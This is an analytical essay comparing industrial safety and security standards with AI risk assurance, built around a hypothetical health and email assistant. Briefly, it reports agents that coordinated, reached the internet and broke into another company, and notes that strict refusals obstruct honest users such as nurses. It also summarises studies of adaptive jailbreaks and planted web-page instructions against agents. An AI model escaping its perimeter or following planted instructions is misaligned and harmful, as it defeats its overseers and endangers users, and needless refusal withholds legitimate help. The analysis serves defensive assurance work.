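Despite these difficulties, the test gives a rate for a described set of questions and another team could repeat it, as a measurement of R should. Nobody in the test was trying to make the chatbots fail.

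### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Researchers often measure resistance to attack in much the same way, by running a fixed list of attacks and reporting the share that succeed, called the attack success rate. But a determined attacker will also try attacks that aren't on the list.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) compared the same defences under a fixed set of jailbreaks and under an adaptive attacker with up to ten attempts. On one of the two models tested, the best defence let through 9.7% of the fixed attacks (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 13.5%) and 45.0% of the adaptive ones (39.5% to 50.7%). Without any defence, the rates were 34.0% and 74.3%. On the other model, the fixed test ranked two of the defences in the wrong order, so a developer who relied on it could have picked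 the weaker one.

Most of the increase came from trying again. An attacker who never saw the model's replies still beat the best defence on 41 of 100 sampled harmful requests.

These results also show a limit of the arithmetic about 300 tries. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 64% of the time, well above the 45.0% that Bayoumi and colleagues observed. This is probably because some harmful requests are easy to get through and others are hard, so repetition adds little for the hard ones. The calculation works for a single request with a steady chance of success, but it can be badly wrong for an average over many different requests.

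Both models in that study are small and fairly old, but newer ones show the same gap. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on web pages containing planted instructions, most of which came from real websites. In their original wording, the instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When they were revised to work against each agent, the range rose to 30.66% to 95.41%.

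The lower figures are worth keeping. They estimate how an agent performs against instructions already on web pages, and an operator who also knew how often users encounter such pages could calculate an expected loss. The higher figures estimate what happens when someone makes the effort to attack that particular agent.

Revised attacks against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, succeeded on 40.57% of tasks when the attacker only wanted to alter the agent's answer, but on 7.90% when the attacker wanted it to change something in an application. The second figure is more relevant to the stolen mail, because that attacker needs the assistant to act. A success rate alone doesn't give W, because W is the size of a loss and the most successful attacks may not be the most damaging.

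Even an adaptive test doesn't measure the worst case. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model it covers, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send 150 queries, but 66% at the largest budget. A larger budget might have lowered the figure further. An automated attacker can also be ineffective. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes cases in which an adaptive search did worse than a fixed attack, and it warns against taking a low attack success rate as a sign of robustness.

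The size of the correction is hard to guess in advance. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences with low success rates under fixed attack reached up to 50.0% under adaptive attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 published defences, most of them with a success rate above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates close to zero. A developer therefore can't take a fixed-attack result and multiply it by some standard factor. (Whether an attack success rate counts the right things as successes is a separate problem.)

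Random tests without a failure give an upper bound on R, the harm rate, at a stated confidence level. Successful attacks give only a lower bound on W, the most damage an attacker can do. An assurance case needs an upper bound because it claims that the risk is no greater than some amount. For the stolen mail, testing alone won't supply an upper bound on W, so the operator has to get it from the design, such as the hold on outgoing messages.

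### Integrity levels and security levels

Industrial engineers faced this problem before AI developers did and ended up with two scales. IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, uses safety integrity levels. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that a safety integrity level is a target probability of dangerous failure for a defined safety function, such as a valve that shuts when a tank is too full. The standard counts failures per demand for functions that rarely have to act, and failures per hour for those that work continuously.

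IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, uses security levels from 1 to 4. Braband (2016) explains in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* that each level corresponds to a type of attacker that the system should withstand.

| Level | Safety integrity level: dangerous failures per demand | Safety integrity level: dangerous failures per hour | Security level: what the system should withstand |
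|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Casual or coincidental violation |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Deliberate violation by simple means, with few resources, generic skills and low motivation |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Sophisticated means, with moderate resources and motivation and knowledge of industrial control systems |
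| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | As level 3, but with extended resources and high motivation |

The rows share a number but have little else in common. A claim about the assistant's dosing advice could be stated as an integrity level, such as fewer than one dangerous answer per 10,000 dosing questions. A claim about its handling of email would be closer to a security level, such as withstanding a stranger who can send it email and spend a week on the attack. Evidence that the assistant meets one of these claims would not show that it meets the other.

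IEC 62443 also divides its security requirements into seven groups, including user authentication, data confidentiality and availability, and an engineer may set a different security level for each. A plant might need level 4 for authentication and level 1 for confidentiality. With four levels and seven groups, there are 16,384 possible combinations, and many of them cannot be ranked against each other. For example, a system with strong authentication and weak confidentiality is neither higher nor lower than one with the reverse.

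The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, similarly assigns automotive safety integrity levels from A to D according to how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how well the driver could control it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares these levels with those of IEC 61508 by expressing both as approximate hourly failure rates. The automotive scale is slightly less strict for the most critical systems, and its lowest level corresponds to about one failure in a million hours.

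The industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, rates attacks by feasibility instead. One method it allows considers how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack would take. The two ratings can differ for the same fault. If a brake fault matters only on a steep hill with a full load, the safety engineer can rate the risk lower because that situation is rare, but an attacker with remote access could wait for it to occur before triggering the fault.

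### Why nobody has an accepted conversion

An engineer would have to know how often each type of attacker will try, and how often they will succeed, to convert a security level into a failure probability. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, says there is "no simple match" between security levels and failure probabilities, and doubts that probability suits security at all. Targeted attacks don't occur at random, and the whole assessment can change as soon as somebody discovers a new vulnerability.

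He does find some common ground between safety and security at security level 1, which concerns casual and unintended violations. Safety engineers already deal with these as operator error and foreseeable misuse. One part of IEC 62443 lists 41 requirements for this level, and railway safety standards directly cover more than half of them. Higher levels concern deliberate attacks, so the overlap at level 1 is not a guide to how well safety standards address them.

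One attempt at a formula, in a draft part of IEC 62443, went badly. The draft had engineers score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each and multiply the two to get a risk score. They then divided the score by 4, which the draft treated as the tolerable risk, subtracted 0.25 and rounded down to get the required security level, with a maximum of 4. For example, a risk score of 16 gives level 3, and a score of 9 gives level 2.

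Braband objected that the draft did not justify the tolerable score of 4, turned one number into one level although a security level has seven parts, and did not explain how an amount of risk reduction relates to a type of attacker. His more basic objection was that the scores only rank things. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so there is no reason to multiply the scores. Under the draft, a trivial event that is certain and a critical event that is only remotely possible both score 5, and both would call for security level 1. The draft failed its vote, and work on it had to start again.

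Johnson and Kelly say that safety and security each have qualitative scales that work reasonably well within their own field, but they found no widely adopted measure that integrates the two. They don't think a single number would be adequate, because it discards too much information about uncertainty. For example, a risk register would show the same number for a one-in-a-million failure rate based on decades of valve records and a one-in-a-million guess about hackers.

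### Cyber LOPA

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) is the most careful attempt at a common scale among these sources. It extends layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which chemical plants use to decide how reliable an emergency system has to be. The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, multiplies this by the probability that every existing protection fails, and compares the result with a target.

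In one example, a reactor could overflow and kill two or more people. The target is at most one overflow in a million years. The control system fails about once in ten years. When it does, a dike around the tank fails to contain the spill one time in 100, and the staff fail to step in one time in ten. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 by 0.1 gives 0.0001 a year, or one overflow in 10,000 years, which is 100 times the target rate. Other causes raise this to 113 times. The plant therefore needs an automatic shut-off that fails at most once in every 113 times it is needed.

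The analyst may multiply these probabilities only if the protections fail independently, and an attack can make them fail together. In this plant, the control system and the shut-off system exchange data, so an attacker who takes over the first may be able to reach and disable the second through that link. Tantawy and colleagues therefore include the probability that a direct attack on the shut-off system succeeds and the probability that an attacker reaches it through a compromised control system. With values of 0.003 and 0.0426, the shut-off system can fail at most once in 500 demands if the plant is to meet its safety target, and a design that ignored attacks would miss that target.

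This is a real achievement because it expresses a security weakness in units that a safety engineer can use. The result depends heavily on the inputs, however. If the probability of a successful direct attack is 0.004 instead of 0.003, the same formula allows only about one failure in 1,400 demands, which moves the shut-off from integrity level 2 to level 3. If the probability is above roughly one in 150, no shut-off can meet the target, however reliable its parts are.

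The method's inputs are its weakest part. There are long records of component failures, but Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed data on how likely an attack is to succeed. They relied on a public database of vulnerabilities and their own experience of trying to break into the system. The method also requires an expected rate of successful attacks, which they set at one per 100 years for the example. They suggest estimating the rate of insider attacks from the number of employees with access, but accept that nobody can accurately estimate the rate of outside attacks over the internet.

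Past data are a poor guide to that number. Johnson and Kelly note that the absence of an attack often reflects a lack of motive, not a lack of means. A plant may have gone 20 years without an attack because nobody wanted to attack it. The assistant's operator is in a worse position, because its product may be only a few months old. One popular post about a new trick could also raise the number of attempts from none to thousands in a day.

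Tantawy and colleagues partly address this by varying the doubtful number and checking how much the result changes. This seems to me the best use of the method. An engineer can learn that the shut-off system is much more sensitive to a direct attack than to one through the control system, and protect it accordingly, without believing any particular attack rate. But the engineer can't treat the final figure as being as well founded as a failure rate from valve records.

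### Rare harms and likely attacks

The contrast between averages for safety and worst cases for security is too neat, and there are good objections from both sides.

Some content harms are rare but severe. Qi and colleagues concede that even a large record of accidents can miss occasional "black swans". Suppose one assistant causes a harm of size 1 in every 1,000 answers, and another causes a harm of size 1,000 in every million. Their expected losses are equal, but in 3,000 random tests the first will probably show about three failures, while the second has a 99.7% chance of showing none. Testers would probably prefer the second assistant, even though its failures are 1,000 times as severe. For dosing advice, an operator should therefore also search for the worst answers an honest parent could get, even though no attacker is involved.

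Safety engineers know that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a machine fails dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, the boundary of the highest integrity level, they would have to run it for about 34,000 years without a failure. They can run many copies at once, but they still rely heavily on how the machine was designed and checked. The assistant's operator must do the same for the stolen mail.

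Security specialists routinely use likelihoods. Braband describes how ISO 27005, a standard for information security risk, combines likelihood with business impact in a matrix. NIST's guidance combines the likelihood that somebody starts an attack with the likelihood that it does damage, and bases the estimate on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. Braband accepts such estimates for business decisions. He is concerned about systems that can kill people, where an approving authority has to accept the result and subjective probabilities are hard to defend.

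Some attacks are also common enough for their frequency to be measured. Chen and colleagues collected more than 32,000 pages with planted instructions that a deployed browser agent encountered in about a year. An operator could track how often its own users encounter such instructions and how often the assistant follows them, just as it tracks dosing errors. These rates would help the operator decide how much to spend on a filter.

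The distinction between the two measures therefore holds, but which one to use depends on how the inputs arise. An average is informative when inputs come from a population that doesn't react to the system, whether the people in it are parents or spammers. When somebody chooses inputs by watching how the system responds, the average over past inputs can be badly misleading. Each of the assistant's failures can arise in either way.

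An operator can record both average harm and worst-case attacks in a single risk register by giving each failure two entries. The first is the rate of harm, with the population of inputs and the definition of harm behind it. The second is the worst result testers managed to force, with the access, time and number of attempts they had. The two entries can't be meaningfully added together.

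## How industry joined its safety and security lifecycles

An operator that records average harm and worst-case attacks separately still has to decide who produces each result, in what order, and who else needs to see it. Industrial engineers organise such work in a lifecycle, the series of stages from concept to retirement that a standard requires safety or security work to follow. Operators of chemical plants and makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices had safety lifecycles long before they gave much thought to hackers. They have mostly added security work alongside the existing safety process and specified what information the two must share.

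### Why safety engineers needed security

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly, such as the shut-off that stops a reactor from overflowing. Engineers who designed such systems used to worry mainly about worn valves, broken sensors and their own mistakes. Then plants began connecting their controllers to other systems, often by radio, to make operation and maintenance easier. IEC records that its committee on industrial automation became concerned about how a security incident could affect a safety function. The committee wondered whether to manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate system".

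*Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) explains that safety protocols traditionally detect transmission errors with checksums and sequence numbers. These checks involve no secret key, so they protect against noise but offer little protection against an attacker.

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety instrumented system at a plant in Saudi Arabia, which used Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* explains that such a system plays no part in day-to-day operation and acts only in dangerous conditions, when it returns the plant to a safe level or shuts it down. The attackers' malware, known as Triton or Trisis, let them take over the controllers remotely. According to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), it could replace the safety system's logic without exploiting any inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products.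 A plant with sound, perfectly maintained controllers could therefore still lose its protection if an attacker gained access to them.

The attackers could have caused a catastrophe by disabling the controllers and then making other equipment malfunction. Instead, a flaw in their code triggered a safety response in June 2017, and the plant shut down. Staff blamed a mechanical glitch. In August several more systems tripped and the plant shut down again. The owners did not call in the investigators who found the malware until then, according to an article that InfoSec News reposted. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* describes this as the first reported direct attack on a safety instrumented system, and notes that nobody had reported any harm. A mechanical fault was a reasonable first guess because there was no known precedent for such an attack, but the attackers gained about two more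 months as a result.

Medical devices show that a general duty to manage risk may not get manufacturers to consider attackers. US manufacturers already had such a duty when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its cybersecurity guidance in 2014. For an insulin pump that accepts commands by radio, a conscientious safety team would list the ways it might deliver too much insulin, such as a worn motor or a typing error, and make each less likely. A deliberate false command has no failure rate, and the team could easily leave it off the list.

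The FDA's 2014 guidance recommended that manufacturers document threats and protections when they applied to sell a device, but FDA guidance isn't binding. Congress set legal requirements in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker of a connected device must now submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must also provide patches and a list of the device's software components.

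These duties have no close equivalent in the analysis of worn motors. PERA's *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, a training module on plant design, explains that engineers can validate a safety design and freeze it, but security may deteriorate unless somebody keeps patching. Congress therefore added specific security duties to the law instead of leaving manufacturers to infer them from the word "risk".

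### A joint risk assessment in eight steps

PERA's module sets out a joint risk assessment taken from a draft IEC specification, TS 63069. The draft combines steps from IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, and IEC 62443, the series on industrial control system security, into a single sequence. Control, safety and cybersecurity engineers do the assessment with process and operations specialists late in preliminary design, before the company fixes its budget and schedule.

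The draft recommends that the two groups work together at some of the steps. The inputs to each step show where one group needs the other's results. The reactor with the automatic shut-off can serve as an example.

1. Define the system. The engineers list the equipment, its functions and its existing protections, and agree who is responsible for the office computers and who for the plant controls. Here the list includes the reactor, its control system, the shut-off and a link through which the supplier maintains the shut-off remotely. Both groups work from this list, so a link missing from it would be missing from both analyses.

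2. Analyse the hazards. The safety engineers work out what could go wrong and how serious it would be. In this case the reactor could overflow and kill people nearby.

3. Allocate safety functions to layers of protection. The control system keeps the level steady, the shut-off closes the inlet if the control system fails, and a dike holds any spill. The safety engineers also mark on the network diagram where the safety controllers are.

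4. Make an initial security assessment. This step needs the safety results, because the security engineers start from the major hazards and their worst consequences. They estimate the risk to each function as if it had no security measures at all. From the hazard analysis they know that an attack on the shut-off could kill somebody, while an attack on the printer in the control room could not.

5. Divide the system into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a communication link between zones. The shut-off might get its own zone, with one conduit to the control system and another to the supplier.

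6. Write the initial safety requirements. The safety engineers now need the security engineers' zone diagram. If the shut-off depends on a level sensor in another zone, the requirements have to say that the conduit must carry that reading.

7. Assess security in detail, if the initial risk is more than the company tolerates. The security engineers examine each zone and conduit for vulnerabilities and likely threats, using the hazards and the initial safety requirements. They might find that anyone with the supplier's password could rewrite the shut-off's logic.

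8. Consolidate the requirements. The two groups combine their full lists, which is joint work by definition. Suppose the safety list says that the supplier must be able to correct a faulty shut-off within an hour, and the security list says that nobody outside the plant may change it.

If the remaining risk is too high, or the two lists can't both be met, the engineers return to the first step and reconsider the system. They could remove the supplier's link and employ a technician on site instead. That would affect the plant's budget, so it makes sense to do the assessment before the budget is final.

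A weakness of this sequence is that hazard analysis comes first, and a safety engineer may reasonably set aside a combination of failures that would almost never happen by accident, such as the control system and the shut-off failing in the same minute. An attacker might be able to cause both failures at once. The detailed security assessment can catch this, but only if the security engineers look beyond the list of hazards they received. The sequence also leaves the company to supply its own measure of tolerable risk, so it doesn't solve the problem of converting between safety and security scales.

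### Two lifecycles and one assumption

The published guidance is less detailed than the draft. IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report, explains how to apply IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It sets no requirements of its own and coordinates the two existing lifecycles without defining a new one. According to Vankeirsbilck's *Co-assuring Security and Safety during Software Development*, the safety and security teams begin with a high-level risk assessment and then work in parallel, each under its own standard. They have to reach a consensus when their results conflict.

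Safety and security even define some terms differently, including risk. IEC 61508, the safety standard, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. IEC 62443, the security standard, defines it as an expected loss, which depends on how likely a given threat is to exploit a given vulnerability and on the consequences. TR 63069 keeps both definitions and labels the word to show which one applies.

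TR 63069 also has three guiding principles. Hunter (2019), a member of the group that wrote it, discusses them in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers.

- "Protection of safety implementations" means that security measures should protect safety systems from threats, and that engineers should evaluate safety functions on the assumption that those measures work.
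- "Protection of security implementations" means, on Hunter's reading, that a safety function must not open a way round the security measures. An emergency password for a railway signalling system might do so if an attacker obtained it.
- "Compatibility of implementations" covers the reverse problem, again on Hunter's reading. An expired security certificate, for example, might lock staff out of the signalling system in an emergency.

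The assumption in the first principle depends on what TR 63069 calls the security environment, an area where all relevant security measures are "in place and effective". *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, 2020) describes it as a security perimeter within which engineers do the safety analysis. The safety team leaves security measures out of its risk assessment because the security team covers them in a separate one.

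Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, attacked this idea shortly before publication. He objected that nobody has to check whether the security analysis is complete, so safety engineers would be relying on protection that might have gaps. He preferred the method of ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, in which analysts list the threats they have considered. A safety engineer can then at least see if a threat is missing from the list.

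Ladkin also argued that completely separate analyses leave no place to resolve contradictions. If an availability engineer wants an airport terminal open day and night, and a security engineer wants it open only when a guard is on duty, somebody has to compare the two requirements. A clause on trade-off analysis in the published text partly addresses this. But Ladkin still considered the notion of a security environment too strong and the accompanying security analysis incomplete (*IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, 2020).

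Hunter concedes that the assumption could have been worded better, but he sees no practical alternative. Nobody can predict how often attackers will succeed against a system with unknown vulnerabilities. When safety engineers can't establish how likely a part is to fail dangerously, they would usually treat the failure as certain and rely on something else. Hunter discusses a railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending trains into each other's path. If an attacker can overwrite its software, no safety function inside that software will help. On his reading, "assume" means that security specialists must first convince their safety colleagues that they have dealt with the worst failure an attack could cause.

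Hunter seems right that the safety calculation needs some assumption of this kind. In Tantawy and colleagues' reactor example, no shut-off could meet the safety target if a direct attack on it was too likely to succeed. But Ladkin is right that an assumption without evidence is worth little. A plant's operator could address both concerns by writing the assumption into the safety case, listing the threats it covers, and naming someone who must withdraw the assumption when a new vulnerability appears.

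It is important to name who will check security assumptions because suppliers can pass them on to whoever builds the final system. The OPC Foundation's specification for sending safety messages between industrial devices contains no security requirements, and its compliance tests leave security out on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms are secure enough. The builder of the final system has to carry out a threat analysis under IEC 62443. This division is reasonable because a protocol's designers can't know which plants will use it, but it fails if the builder assumes that the supplier has already done the analysis.

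### What became of the joint specifications

IEC tried to add detail in a second document, PAS 63325, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020). It gave requirements for coordinating safety and security work in risk assessment, development, operation and decommissioning, and for managing changes. It stated that it was not meant to define a completely new lifecycle.

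A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that needs only a simple majority of votes. It can last two years, with one extension of up to two more, and IEC must then turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. IEC published PAS 63325 in December 2020 and withdrew it on 2 January 2025, just after the four-year limit, so the withdrawal doesn't show that anyone found the content wrong.

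According to PERA, IEC is combining PAS 63325 and TR 63069 into TS 63069, the specification with the eight steps. Vankeirsbilck said in May 2025 that TR 63069 was on its way to becoming a technical specification. In July 2026, IEC's catalogue still listed the first edition of the report, published in 2019, whose contents were to stay unchanged until 2026. CENELEC, a European standards body, finished reviewing its own version in February 2026 and decided to confirm it. The official guidance on joining the two lifecycles therefore consists of a seven-year-old report, an expired specification and a draft.

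*Security Informed Safety* (2025), from SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, found little guidance on how to structure a joint safety and security argument, so it offers a framework for one.

Joining safety and security work at the top of an organisation has been easier to agree on. The IET, a British engineering institution, brought together its functional safety and cybersecurity networks to identify a need for a joint code of practice. Vankeirsbilck reports that the first of the code's 15 principles makes the board accountable for both safety and security, and that another treats them as "coordinated views" of one engineering process. The board can be accountable for both even if different people do the safety and security work.

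### Machines, cars and aircraft

For factory machinery, the link between safety and security is narrower. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (TS 63074, 2023) replaced a 2019 technical report. It covers security only where threats could affect a machine's safe operation, and it identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that apply. It excludes physical bypasses, such as taping down the switch on a safety gate, even though they can defeat the same safety function.

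According to Beuster and colleagues, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires that a machine's connections not lead to hazardous situations. A draft standard, prEN 50742, would require cryptographic protection within safety messages, at a level set by the harm that corrupted data could cause. In their test, the extra data for this protection reduced the number of devices a wireless channel could carry from four, with safety checks alone, to two. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets general cybersecurity requirements for products but does not explicitly address how cyber threats affect functional safety.

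Carmakers use ISO 26262 for functional safety and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity. In the concept phase, they analyze hazards from electrical and electronic faults under the first standard and threats from attackers under the second. Both standards require a company to maintain communication between the disciplines, and ISO/SAE 21434 takes its ratings for safety harm from ISO 26262. The two analyses and their assurance cases remain separate.

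The second edition of ISO 26262 also has an annex on where safety and security work should interact. Schmittner, Ma and colleagues, whose institute took part in developing it, saw these interactions as groundwork for a workflow with shared phases. Communication may still be poor in practice, however. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* notes that different teams typically do the two analyses, and that they may duplicate work or produce conflicting information if they don't share enough.

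Aircraft makers follow a process specification that the American body RTCA publishes as DO-326A and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-202A. It covers deliberate, unauthorised electronic interference that could make an aircraft unsafe. It excludes hijackers, bombs, and any theft of passengers' data that doesn't affect the aircraft's safety. Security engineers take the failure conditions, rated by severity up to catastrophic, from the safety assessment and investigate whether an attacker could cause them. They report their findings to the safety and design engineers, because a new security measure may change a system that the safety engineers have already assessed.

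| Industry | What passes between safety and security work | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Process plants (TR 63069) | A high-level risk assessment at the start, and any conflicts between requirements | The lifecycles, detailed risk assessments and definitions of risk |
| Machinery (TS 63074) | The safety functions that an attack could defeat | Security with no effect on safety, and physical tampering |
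| Cars (ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434) | Information through required communication channels, and ratings of safety harm | The hazard and threat analyses, and the assurance cases |
| Aircraft (DO-326A/ED-202A) | Failure conditions and their severity in one direction, security findings in the other | The methods of analysis, and the plans for certifying safety and security |

In machinery and aviation, the joint safety and security process covers a security problem only if it could make the machine or aircraft unsafe. Under that rule, the process would cover a planted instruction that makes the health and email assistant double a child's dose, but not the stolen mail. Some proposals for a single AI process would cover both, which goes further than these industries have.

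### Where the comparison with AI holds

The assistant's operator could follow much of the eight-step assessment. Pharmacists would list the dangerous dosing errors and their worst consequences, and security specialists would use that list to work out who could cause each error on purpose. Together they would identify early the risk that an instruction hidden on a web page could change a dose, which two teams working separately might both miss. The operator could also put the email-sending function and its hold on outgoing messages in a separate zone outside the language model.

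Staff at the Saudi plant mistook an attack for an accident. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in July 2026, when they handled the effects of their agents' activity as an ordinary security incident without knowing that the agents were coordinating. Both explanations were plausible, but people who knew security at the plant, or safety at OpenAI, might have questioned them sooner.

### Where it fails

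Industrial safety work starts from a defined hazard and a specified function. IEC defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". For the reactor, the event is an overflow, the function is to close the inlet when the contents rise above a certain level, and the safe state is a closed inlet. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether customers will use it to advise parents, draft contracts or run a warehouse, so it can't finish the first of the eight steps, on which the others depend. The assistant's operator is better placed because it knows that dosing and email are part of the product, though users will also ask about many things it didn't plan for.

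A plant can usually reach a safe state by shutting down, though it loses production. A language model often has no safe state. An assistant can refuse to answer, but if a child has just swallowed some tablets, the refusal may itself do harm. Aircraft engineers can't switch everything off in mid-flight, so they have to decide what should happen after each kind of failure. They can do that because they know what every system on the aircraft is for.

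The wrong dose also differs from a typical functional safety problem because nothing has to break. Schmittner and colleagues describe a closer equivalent in cars, called safety of the intended functionality. A driving system may make a hazardous decision without any fault in the usual sense, perhaps because its sensors or algorithms aren't good enough. Carmakers have a separate standard for this, so even their safety work no longer follows one process. An AI developer seeking a precedent for content harms would probably learn more from that standard than from IEC 61508.

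TR 63069's assumption that security is effective is even harder to defend for AI. A plant can put its shut-off in a protected zone and restrict who can send it commands, but a language model has to accept text from users and web pages to be useful, and that text can contain an attack. Adapted instructions often succeeded against every agent that Chen and colleagues tested, so a dosing team that assumed effective protection would be wrong about all of them. The assumption is more reasonable for a control outside the model, such as the hold on outgoing mail.

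A security perimeter also relies on the equipment inside it not trying to get out. That holds for a reactor, but OpenAI's agents found a route to the internet and broke into another company. Engineers already plan for malicious insiders, and an AI operator can treat an agent as one, but then the system being protected is also a possible attacker.

Finally, the assistant's safety work can't be done once and left alone. At a plant, engineers can validate the shut-off once and repeat the work only when the design changes, while the security team keeps up with new vulnerabilities. The assistant's operator may change the model several times a year, and each change can alter both its dosing advice and its resistance to attack. Both teams would have to test again each time, so they have a stronger reason to share a release schedule than engineers at a plant do.

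## Conflicts between safety and security requirements

Even if the dosing team and the security team test every new version of the health and email assistant together, they may want incompatible changes. The security team wants the assistant to hold each outgoing message until the user confirms it, while the dosing team may want it to alert a doctor at once when a parent reports an overdose. The argument for one process depends on a fix for one kind of failure affecting the other, which clearly happens here. Industrial engineers have had the same problem with doors, engines and reactors, and some of their solutions also work for AI.

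### What counts as a conflict

The draft IEC specification that PERA summarises defines a conflict between safety and security as a situation in which a system can't achieve its required performance because safety measures and security countermeasures "are not coordinated". Under this definition, two teams can have a conflict without disagreeing. The wording is a little optimistic, since it suggests that coordination always resolves the conflict. Some requirements remain incompatible however well the teams coordinate, and someone then has to relax one of them.

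Conflict, or antagonism, is one of four relations between safety and security that *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) adopts from an earlier survey.

- Antagonism: the requirements or measures work against each other. A locked door can trap people in a fire, but an unlocked one lets burglars in.
- Conditional dependency: one property depends on the other. A reactor's automatic shut-off is no protection if an attacker can rewrite its logic.
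- Mutual reinforcement: a measure for one property also helps the other. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, give the example of a message authentication code, which makes a separate checksum unnecessary.
- Independence: neither affects the other. If the assistant rounds doses more carefully, a stranger will find it no easier or harder to steal mail.

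Safety and security can be related in more than one way in the same incident. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (Arnaboldi and Aspinall, 2022) analyses the outage that took Facebook and WhatsApp offline for about six hours in October 2021. A faulty update got past an automatic check, and a safety procedure then disconnected the company's DNS servers from the internet. Browsers and apps need these servers to find the company's services. An attacker could also have taken the servers down, so the possible causes were independent. The remedies were antagonistic, because the safety remedy was to log in remotely and repair the servers, and the security remedy was to disable remote login. Facebook had disabled remote login, so engineers had to go to the machines in person. A risk register that listed only causes would not have included this conflict.

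It is hard to know how common conflicts are. Asplund, McDermid and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety*, describe an ordinary project in which 16% of the requirements concerned security and 5% of those, or 0.8% of all requirements, had unexpected interactions with safety. Late changes to software can cost up to 25 times as much as the original work, so they suggest that catching the interactions early could save 20% (25 × 0.8%). This is close to the maximum, because it applies the highest cost to every interaction and assumes early discussion would catch them all.

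Companies may also fail to notice conflicts. Tahara, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) questioned seven people at five large Japanese makers of industrial products for *Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety Teams*. Some reported few clashes between safety and security. One explanation was that the teams assessed risks separately, so they didn't notice conflicts. Another was that security staff find it hard to argue once somebody raises a safety risk.

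Merging safety and security analyses doesn't necessarily help. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 modelling methods, one of which puts component failures and attack steps in a single diagram without distinguishing them. Engineers can keep using their existing software, but without that distinction they can't study trade-offs between safety and security.

### A door that must open and stay shut

Car doors should keep thieves out but let rescuers in after a crash. Kia's *Door lock/unlock features*, a page of an owner's manual, describes doors that lock automatically above 10 miles per hour and unlock when an impact sets off the airbags. To exploit this, a thief would have to crash the car. However, the doors may stay locked if the battery or the unlocking system malfunctions. Unlocking only releases the lock, as KrASIA's *Why car doors may fail to open after a crash* explains, so someone still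 has to pull the handle.

Nigam and colleagues write down a similar conflict for a building's emergency door as two rules:

- If there is a fire, the door is unlocked.
- If nobody has authenticated, with a card or code for example, the door is locked.

If there is a fire and nobody has authenticated, the door would have to be both locked and unlocked. Nigam and colleagues remove this contradiction by changing the second rule so that the door is locked if nobody has authenticated and there is no fire. A program can find such contradictions automatically, which is useful when a system has thousands of requirements.

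The rules are now consistent, but an intruder can open the door by setting off the fire alarm, a trick Kolb and colleagues mention. The car is better protected because faking a crash is much harder than pressing an alarm button.

AI developers face a version of this conflict when they decide what a model should refuse. A nurse at a poisons centre and a poisoner may both need to know what dose of a medicine is lethal. A security engineer may ask for a working attack on a hospital's software to check that a patch stops it, and a criminal may ask for the same attack. Stricter refusals obstruct all of them, and may obstruct the honest users more, because a nurse in a hurry will probably give up after one refusal, while a determined attacker will reword the request.

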